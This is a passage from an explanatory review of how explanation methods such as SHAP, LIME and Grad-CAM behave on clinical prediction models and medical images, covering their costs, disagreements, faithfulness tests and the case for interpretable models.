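If a treatment could remove A, the first model's risk would fall to 0.10, while the second model's would fall only to 0.40. A doctor who took the explanation to mean that removing A lowers risk by 0.30 would be right about the second model but would underestimate the reduction in the first by half. The SHAP values are correct for both models, but they divide the 0.60 fairly between the two findings, even though in the first model it comes from the two together.

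The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. On a ward where every patient already has A, a hospital might use a patient with A but not B as its reference. In the first model, B's value would then be 0.60 and A's would be zero, for the same patient and the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that studies should always report such choices next to the numbers, because every attribution method makes assumptions.

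A longer explanation can remove the ambiguity between the two models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes separating an input's effect on its own from its effect in combination with others. Relative to a patient with neither finding, the explanation of the first model would assign zero to A, zero to B and 0.60 to the pair. For the second model, the values would be 0.30, 0.30 and zero. This works well with two findings, but a full explanation of a model with 60 inputs would include 1,770 pairs, plus any larger groups.

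### The cost of computing Shapley values

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets and ten have 1,024, but 60 have 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer evaluating a million subsets per second would need about 36,500 years to explain one patient's score.

Software avoids most of this work by taking shortcuts. One is to try a random sample of the possible orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does. It weights the subsets by a rule that Lundberg and Lee derived from Shapley's formula. Some types of model need no sampling. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's measurement and the average. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure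 of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

Kernel SHAP and LIME rely on sampling, so the numbers they assign to a patient's features can vary between runs even when neither the patient nor the model has changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared this variation with the effect of grouping patients' ages into bands. Grouping changed Kernel SHAP's number for age by more than the sampling noise in all six conditions tested, but it did so for LIME in only two, at least on the raw scale. A clinician who saw LIME's number for age change might therefore be seeing only sampling noise.

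Even with shortcuts, explanations can take a long time to compute. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They estimated that explaining predicted risk of death for all 137,778 patients would take about 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and concluded that both were computationally infeasible for this kind of data.

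That conclusion seems too strong for some uses. Three hundred hours is about eight seconds per patient, which is tolerable for a doctor who asks about one score, and a hospital could split the work among several computers. But a hospital that rescored 500 inpatients every 15 minutes would need over an hour on the same equipment to explain each round. Methods that use a network's internal calculations can be much faster, but they don't work on every network.

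### Correlated laboratory values

SHAP requires an estimate of what a model would predict if an input's value were missing, and when inputs are correlated, there are two reasonable ways to make that estimate. Creatinine and urea are waste products that both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose that in a hospital's data they are always both high or both normal, with half of the patients in each group. A model uses only creatinine and predicts a risk of 0.70 when it is high and 0.10 when it is normal, so the average prediction is 0.40. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with high values for both.

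The first approach fills in a missing input from randomly chosen reference patients, regardless of the patient's other results. The model never uses urea, so knowing that it is high doesn't change the expected prediction. Creatinine gets all 0.30 and urea gets zero. The second approach fills in only values that fit the known results. If urea is high, creatinine must be high too, so the expected prediction rises to 0.70 as soon as either result is known. Creatinine and urea then get 0.15 each.

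Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches always agree only if the inputs are independent, which laboratory values seldom are. The first approach is more faithful to the model, but it requires running the model on patients with high creatinine and normal urea, and this hospital has none. The second uses only realistic patients, but it assigns importance to a test that the model ignores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way, then approximated it in the first way by assuming independent inputs, which made the calculation easier. Readers can't tell which version produced a chart labelled only "SHAP".

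One remedy is to give a single number to a group of inputs that move together. Here, "kidney function" would get 0.30 under either approach. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some theoretical support by proving that attributions to individual inputs can fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to groups can succeed. But somebody has to choose the groups, and a developer can't tell from a grouped explanation which of the two tests the model uses.

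Correlated inputs also make a model's weights hard to interpret, even when the model is simple. Markus, Rijnbeek and Reps built more than 450 models with LASSO, a form of logistic regression that drops inputs it doesn't need. They used seven databases from the United States, Germany and Japan to predict nine outcomes, including strokes and heart attacks. When two inputs are highly correlated, LASSO is likely to keep one and ignore the other. The selected inputs differed considerably between models for the same outcome, and an input could raise the predicted risk in one model and lower it in another. Most of the differences among the top inputs came from the choice of database, so some may reflect real differences between patients. Even so, the weights are poor evidence about what causes a stroke, although anyone can read them.

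### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; later published in *PNAS*) proves that failures like the one with findings A and B are possible for any patient and any input, under fairly mild assumptions.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the number it would have got by itself. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference value to the patient's value. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value, and that some reference patients lie outside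 that range. The model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and very differently elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls as lactate increases from its current value. The theorem implies that no rule using only the attributions is guaranteed to answer this better than guessing. The rule's guaranteed sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 100%, the same total as a coin toss.

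For example, two models whose only input is lactate can both predict a risk of 0.30 at the patient's value of 2.6 and average 0.20 over the reference patients. Completeness then requires an attribution of +0.10, the difference, in both cases. But one model's curve may be rising at 2.6 while the other's is falling. The attribution depends on the curve's height at the patient's value and its average over the reference patients, but the doctor asked about its slope. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a flexible family of models contains one for every combination of attribution and local behaviour. Even an attribution of zero doesn't show that the curve is flat, since it can pass through its average value while rising steeply.

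This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether attributions could be used to predict how a network would respond to changes in an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the region near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. None of the datasets was clinical, and the tabular ones had roughly ten inputs each, so the size of the problem in hospital models is uncertain.

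Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved something narrower, a limit on what a user can infer from one kind of attribution. Attributions are still reliable for linear models, and a network's gradient, which is its slope at the patient's exact values, still correctly describes the effect of a small enough change in those values.

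A user can also test the model directly by changing the lactate value, running the model again and looking at the new score. Enough repetitions will give a reliable answer. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs could detect more than 90% of cases in which it is sensitive to small changes in a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For one laboratory value, though, a few dozen runs would be enough to plot a useful curve, which a doctor could read more easily than a Shapley value.

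### When methods disagree about the same patient

Data scientists often run several explanation methods and get different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often met this problem. They then compared six methods on models that predicted reoffending, credit risk, news topics and the contents of photographs. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. But SHAP and LIME ranked patches of photographs in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would be identical. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs, and it was as strong or stronger for a neural network than for logistic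 regression.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a linear model adds 5 points for each unit of lactate, and a patient's lactate is average. A method that reports slopes will give lactate a 5 and may rank it first. SHAP will give it zero, because this patient's lactate doesn't move the score away from the average. The doctor needs to know what each number measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

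Hospital data show a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) explained predictions made by decision-tree models and neural networks on two Australian datasets. It applied SHAP to both model types, and also applied Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a network's output back through its layers, to the neural networks. For adults at risk of deteriorating on a ward, all the explanations named the same top input in 84% of cases, the same top two, in either order, in 20%, and the same top three in under 3%. For children at risk of readmission, they agreed on the top input in 55% of cases and on the top two in under 1%.

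These figures combine disagreement between models with disagreement between explanation methods. They may also overstate the practical problem. The team's clinical adviser considered exact agreement on rank uninformative because vital signs depend on each other. If one explanation names low oxygen saturation and another names a high oxygen flow rate, both point the nurse towards the patient's breathing. Other differences are harder to explain this way. An administrative fact such as length of stay was the top reason for 37% of the correct predictions when the researchers applied SHAP to the trees, 13% when they applied it to the network, and 2.7% with Deep Taylor Decomposition.

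In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. Logistic regression, the simplest model, had the lowest average overlap, at 2.5 out of five. This goes against the trend Krishna and colleagues saw, and suggests that complexity is only one source of disagreement. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that both the choice of model and correlation among inputs strongly affect SHAP and LIME.

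Sometimes one of the methods is worse than the others. Fan and colleagues tested three networks on three prediction tasks and scored each explanation method with deletion tests. In three of the nine combinations, LIME did worse than highlighting inputs at random. SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine but scored below Integrated Gradients in seven. Deletion scores have the faults described earlier, and the team gave LIME only 200 altered copies per patient, which may be too few for long hospital records. Still, a clinic using LIME with similar settings would have reason to doubt its explanations. Agreement with another method would not remove that doubt, because two methods can share the same mistake.

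### When equally accurate models disagree

Even a perfect explanation method would leave the difficulty that many medical problems have several models that predict about equally well from different evidence. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* gives an example from breast cancer, in which four of five tests based on gene activity largely agreed on patients' prognosis despite using very different inputs. This can happen when many measurements reflect the same underlying disease, because a model can then do well with any of several sets of them.

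Thackshanaramana tried to measure how far explanations differ when predictions agree, by training five types of model on each dataset and keeping the cases in which all five gave the same yes-or-no answer. Comparing the models' SHAP rankings two at a time gave 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of these, the correlation between the rankings was below 0.5, and in 76.8%, the two models differed on at least one of the top three inputs. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to interactions between inputs, which trees can represent but a linear model can't.

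The study probably exaggerates the effect. Two models can give the same yes-or-no prediction when one estimates the risk at 51% and the other at 99%, and their explanations should then differ. Logistic regression was also three or four percentage points less accurate on average than the trees, and the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the regression. But those differences can't account for all of the disagreement, because the tree-based models had similar accuracy and used the same version of SHAP, and their explanations still differed fairly often.

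Clinical studies that compare several models show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, a study of blood clots in hospital patients, a central line (a tube into a large vein) was the most important input in two models. It was not in the top ten in a third, possibly because importance was calculated differently for that model. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* describes a patient with lung cancer whose age had a LIME weight of 0.15 when the model was trained on balanced data and 0.01 when it was trained on the original data, in which cancer was rare. Both weights may have been correct, since retraining produced a different model.

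Two equally good models can give different reasons for the same alert. A developer who wants to know why the hospital's own model raised the alert can ignore this, because the explanation only has to describe that model. But a doctor who treats the reasons as facts about the patient may be misled, since she would have read different reasons if the hospital had bought the other model.

Researchers who want to learn about the disease can look for reasons that hold across many good models. *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* does this with a large set of regression models and estimates how uncertain each input's importance is. In a clinical study, it found that race had no significant importance, which justified leaving it out of the final model, whereas a conventional procedure had kept it. Thackshanaramana suggests a similar check for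 individual patients, using the average agreement among several models' explanations. When four models agreed closely, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they agreed poorly. The check takes more work, since a hospital has to build and explain several models to use one.

### When a partial explanation is enough

Afroogh and colleagues argue that a completely faithful explanation of a black box model would be the same as the model, so the model would no longer be a black box. Any shorter explanation must differ from the model somewhere, and users usually can't tell where. Rudin makes much the same argument and favours simpler models as the solution.

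An explanation can leave things out and still be useful if its contents suit the reader's needs. Family doctors rely every day on discharge letters that omit most of a patient's chart, but whoever writes the letter knows what the family doctor needs and chooses the contents accordingly. SHAP ranks inputs by the size of their contribution, regardless of what the reader wants to know. For a short explanation of a model to be useful, someone has to choose a narrow question first and check that the method answers it.

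SHAP can help developers find faults in a model. If it fills in missing inputs without regard to the others, an input that the model ignores always gets exactly zero, so a value clearly larger than the sampling noise shows that the model uses that input. A developer who finds a large value for "antibiotics ordered" in a sepsis model therefore knows that the model uses it, even if the number is a poor guide to what would happen without the order. She can then retrain the model without that input, and would lose an afternoon if the lead were false. Afroogh and colleagues accept debugging as a legitimate use of explanations and direct their criticism at those meant to earn users' trust.

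A zero for race in one patient's explanation does not show that the model ignores race, because effects can cancel out. It also does not rule out inputs that stand in for race, such as postcode. An auditor would do better to change the recorded race in many patients' records, see whether the scores move, and then compare the model's errors between groups.

Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend SHAP for showing which inputs set one patient's prediction apart from the average. They advise against using it to show how risk changes with a variable, for which they suggest plotting the model's output as that variable changes. They also warn that SHAP can be unstable for patients near a decision threshold, often the ones for whom a doctor most wants a second opinion.

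A partial explanation is least safe when the reader's question is open-ended or about treatment. "Lactate: +8" can correctly report how much lactate contributes to the difference between a patient's score and the average. But a doctor can conclude that lowering the lactate would take 8 points off the score only if the model is additive or someone has confirmed it by rerunning the model with a lower value.

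## How heat maps on medical images are made and where they fail

A chest X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels still gives a network 50,176 inputs. A radiologist couldn't use a list of 50,176 numbers, so explanation methods colour the image instead, usually with red where the influence on the output was greatest. Medical teams mostly make these heat maps with Grad-CAM. A heat map shows which part of the image raised the network's score, but it doesn't fully explain why.

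### How Grad-CAM works

An image network passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last layer that still preserves position because they expected its patterns to be the most meaningful.

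Suppose the network scores an X-ray for pneumonia. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of that score for every cell of every feature map, which is how fast the score would change if the cell's value rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the pneumonia score before the network converts it to a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the map. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

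H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, it enlarges the grid H to the size of the X-ray. A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each, and weights of 0.5 and −0.4, would give these values:

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

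The heat map is brightest at the upper right and blank on the left, although the left side of the image contained evidence against pneumonia. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to show only evidence for the finding, and because maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects. But a radiologist with a borderline case might want to see the evidence against the finding as well.

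Many networks, including DenseNet-121, which is often used for chest X-rays, finish by averaging each feature map and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In such a network, the weighted sums add up to the score, apart from a constant. In the toy example, they add up to 0.6. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map then only rearranges the score, so it can't be independent evidence that the score is right.

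### Five-centimetre cells

DenseNet-121 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. If the X-ray covers 35 cm of the patient from side to side, each cell is 5 cm across. A lung nodule 1 cm wide fills about 3% of one cell's area.

The software blends each cell smoothly into its neighbours as it enlarges the grid, so the reader sees a soft cloud instead of separate cells. The brightest point looks precise, but it normally falls in the middle of the hottest cell, wherever in the cell the evidence was. If the nodule sits in a corner of the cell, the peak will be almost 3 cm away from it, even though Grad-CAM picked the right cell. Each cell's value also depends on pixels outside the cell, so the true source may be even further away.

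Some networks have finer grids. Those that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used had 14 × 14 cells, each of which would be 2.5 cm across on the same X-ray. Taking the map from an earlier layer with smaller cells is a poor solution, since they found that earlier layers in one family of networks were much worse at distinguishing classes of object.

They addressed this by combining Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a method that traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative values at each layer. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, produces pictures sharp enough to show a cat's stripes, but some of that sharpness may have little to do with the network.

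### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced nearly the same maps.

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Heat maps made with Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

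Clinicians may not notice the problem. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly.

The result for the guided methods is less settled than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that it depends on the images used. In a photograph of a single bird, a map from almost any network will tend to show the bird. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognise only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

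Grad-CAM also passed when Arun and colleagues, a team that included Adebayo, scrambled networks for chest X-rays. Their criterion was different: a method passed if scrambling changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Grad-CAM passed in every one of these studies that tested it, which is good evidence that its maps depend on what the network has learned, though they could still be inaccurate.

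### Pointing at the disease

Researchers can check a heat map's accuracy, at least roughly, against outlines drawn by radiologists. Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods this way on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They scored the maps from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to maps that covered more of the outlined area and less outside it.

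The baseline was a single map, made by averaging all the outlines from the training and validation images and used for every patient, so it contained no information about the individual patient. It scored 0.142 for pneumothorax. Grad-CAM did not do significantly better, and four other methods did significantly worse. For pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465 and beat Grad-CAM. Only XRAI outperformed the average map on both datasets, scoring 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, but it failed the scrambling test on both.

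Networks that the team trained specifically to locate the disease scored higher, at 0.404 and 0.596. The comparison was uneven because these networks had learned from radiologists' outlines, which the others never saw. Still, a hospital that wants to know where the pneumonia is could reasonably decide to buy a system designed to locate it.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat map methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding, and a second group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was still about a quarter lower than the second group's. On a more lenient test, which counts a hit if the map's brightest point falls anywhere inside the outline, it did 29% worse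 than the second group on average and 66% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, numerous or oddly shaped, as one would expect from such large cells. It overlapped better than the second group for two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The result for tubes, pacemakers and other devices is harder to interpret. The network detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on a device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong place, or the network may have learned that very ill patients tend to have devices and was using signs of illness to predict them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the map or the model is at fault.

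These comparisons are several years old, and few clinical teams have made similar ones since. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that most of the heat maps had not been evaluated by radiologists or other experts.

### Can a map warn of a mistake?

When a hospital installs a new AI system, its radiologists need to know which of the system's findings to doubt. Vendors often suggest that heat maps help, because radiologists can see when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They trained DenseNet-121 and a newer type of network, a vision transformer, on X-rays from one US hospital. They examined about 300,000 decisions by each network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' findings were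 false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

The newer network, a transformer, had less accurate maps than DenseNet-121. At Stanford, Grad-CAM's brightest point landed inside the radiologists' outline for 38% of findings with the transformer and 58% with DenseNet-121, compared with 89% for radiologists asked to mark one point. Accuracy also varied widely. At the original hospital, DenseNet-121's map hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time, but the heart is easy to hit because it is large and always in much the same place. In Hanoi, the map hit thickening of the lining around the lungs 5% of the time.

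To see whether maps reveal mistakes, the team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the map's colour, the measure is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which was a typical value for DenseNet-121. At the original hospital, a correct finding had a more chest-centred map than a false alarm 48% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 52% for the transformer, about what chance would produce. The network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the alarm threshold, separated correct findings from false alarms 65% and 66% of the time.

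In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's maps became somewhat informative, at 62%, but confidence still did better, at 69%. Of all the findings the model reported there, 57% were false alarms. A hospital that could review only half of them would get 42% false alarms by choosing the findings with the highest confidence, and 50% by choosing those with the most chest-centred maps. At the original hospital, however, choosing by map was slightly worse than not choosing at all. The team had also fitted a rule there for using the maps, and it made error detection worse when they applied it in Hanoi.

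Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, since a map centred on the wrong lung scores as well as one centred on the correct lung. A radiologist might notice more. Still, the study makes it hard to defend a simple rule such as "distrust the finding if the colour falls outside the chest", and it suggests that hospitals should display the model's confidence before adding a map.

### Scans in three dimensions and models that answer questions

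Heat maps for CT and MRI must highlight the right slice as well as the right spot within it. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The paper promotes a different network with its own maps, and only one radiologist did the rating, but these limitations are unlikely to explain a score of zero out of 150.

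Vision-language models take an image and a question, such as whether the heart is enlarged, and write an answer. Developers often explain the answer with a map of the model's attention weights. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested such maps on chest X-rays by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. If the attention map were faithful, covering the bright patches would shift that preference the most.

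Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the attention a model gave each patch of an X-ray with the patch's influence on the output, which they measured by covering the patch with grey. In the first dataset, the correlation between attention and influence was between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of Google's MedGemma and −0.12 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL, so the patches that were brighter on the heat map mattered slightly less, if anything. On another set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was about +0.06, and the safest conclusion is that attention and influence were nearly unrelated. Covering a patch with grey has the drawbacks of any deletion test, but the first dataset also showed no positive correlation when the patches were filled in other ways.

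A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. It still produced an attention map, and a radiologist who saw colour over the heart would have no reason to suspect that the model had barely used the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologists' outlines. Their positive control, Grad-CAM on an ordinary chest X-ray network, placed about 21% inside, so the low figure alone is not strong evidence against the methods.

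### Different methods, different maps

Explanation methods disagree on images, just as SHAP and LIME do on tables of clinical data. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) applied five methods to three networks that look for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. Averaged over the networks, the Dice coefficient between the areas that two methods highlighted ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, depending on the pair. At 0.52, the two areas share about a third of the tissue they cover between them.

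Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately instead of using one average per feature map, matched pathologists' outlines most closely. SHAP did best on deletion tests, and the original Grad-CAM came last on both tests.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (best network) | Average fall in score in deletion test | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
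| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Overlap here is the shared area divided by the combined area. Running time matters because one slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 patches. At 14.2 seconds per patch, SHAP would need about 39 hours for a 10,000-patch slide, while Grad-CAM++ could finish it in ten minutes.

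To deal with the disagreement, Costa da Silva proposes showing pathologists the regions that at least two methods highlight. That would remove some errors specific to one method, but not those the methods share. He also found that more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81, and infers that the networks had learned real signs of cancer. But the study had only three networks, and therefore only three levels of accuracy, so the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

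Which heat-map method differs from the others can change with the model, so a hospital can't settle the question once for all models. Chapagai and colleagues measured how chest-centred the maps were. For DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed, and LIME differed. For the transformer, SHAP and LIME agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed.

### The right place for the wrong reason

Even if a method had none of these faults and always coloured exactly the pixels that raised the score, the reader would still have to guess which property of those pixels the model had used.

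Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest to let the trapped air out. As Arun and colleagues note, a drain on an X-ray implies a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to look for drains. Its heat map would highlight the affected side of the chest, where the radiologist expects it to, and she would probably conclude that the model had detected the air. The model would then miss untreated patients, who need it most. A sharper map would help if the drain and the air were far enough apart, but not if the model relied on the texture that a particular scanner gives to lung tissue, because the texture and the disease occupy the same pixels.

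*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists other reasons a heat map can highlight a lesion without showing the model's evidence, including the structure of the image and how software prepared it. Some evidence also has no specific location. Arun and colleagues give the example of a portable X-ray machine, which staff tend to use for patients who are already in hospital and more likely to have pneumonia. The machine's effect may be spread over the whole image, but a heat map still has to highlight particular areas.

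Selvaraju and colleagues wrote of their own example that the coarse map locates the cat but leaves it unclear why the network calls it a tiger cat. To find out which property matters, a developer has to change it and leave the rest of the image alone. She could digitally remove the drain and see whether the score falls, or measure the model's accuracy only in patients without drains. Neither check needs a heat map, although a heat map might have given her the idea.

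### Finding faults

Heat maps are most useful for giving developers ideas to investigate. When a map highlights the lungs, the model may still be right or wrong for many reasons. But if it highlights a letter in the corner of the film, something is almost certainly wrong, because that part of the image can't show pneumonia. Five-centimetre cells are small enough to reveal this. Developers can also look at hundreds of maps, so it doesn't matter much if some are misleading.

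The best-known example comes from the first year of the pandemic, when many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Developers had typically collected the COVID-19 training images from one source and the rest from another, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

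Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes an audit in which heat maps were only one part. The researchers built a network representative of those in dozens of studies, then varied it to produce hundreds of models, in case any single model had a chance quirk. Accuracy dropped when they tested the models on X-rays from new sources, which suggested that the models had learned shortcuts but did not show which ones.

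DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to look for cues the model might be using. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted areas such as the edges of the image and the letters or arrows that radiographers add to mark left and right. To check these cues, the team trained another kind of network to redraw COVID-negative images as positive ones and looked at what it altered. They also edited images directly, for instance by swapping the markers of two X-rays, and observed how the model's scores changed. These direct edits are the strongest evidence that the markers mattered, because they changed the suspected cue and little else.

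Testing a model on new X-rays can show a hospital that it doesn't work, but the test can miss a shortcut if the new X-rays come from a hospital with the same habits as the first. The accuracy figures would then look fine, and the developers would need another reason to suspect the model, such as a red patch over an arrow on the heat map. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that the findings contradict the belief that confounding is less of a danger when datasets come from similar sources.

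## Models built to be understandable, and what they cost in accuracy

A developer who discovers that a chest X-ray network relies on radiographers' markers still has to repair a model that nobody can understand. The alternative is to build an interpretable model from the start. Many researchers assume such models are less accurate, which in medicine means missing more disease. The evidence for that assumption is weak for short tables of clinical data and much stronger for images.

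### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages, diagnoses and laboratory results. When such data is well prepared, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

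One of Rudin's reasons is that an analyst who can read a model notices mistakes in the data, fixes them and trains a better model. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, but reading the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. Most published comparisons use a fixed dataset, so they miss this benefit.

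Her other reason builds on the Rashomon effect. If many different models come close to the best possible accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a simple model exists for any particular disease. Rudin attributes the large number of good models partly to finite data, so the argument should be weaker for a developer with ten million records than for one with two thousand.

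Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, agree that simple models can match complex ones, but say that some do lose accuracy and that developers should decide case by case whether the loss is acceptable. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) measured such a loss outside medicine, when predicting high-ozone days from 72 inputs. A model with only one input had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.878 for a model with five.

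Rudin objects to curves like this because anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. A hospital needs to know whether the best readable model, built with equal care, is less accurate than the best black box. In the ozone example, the best restricted model was nearly as accurate as an unrestricted one and used far fewer inputs.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve, reads off one number per curve and adds the numbers up. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also includes selected pairs of inputs:

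g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

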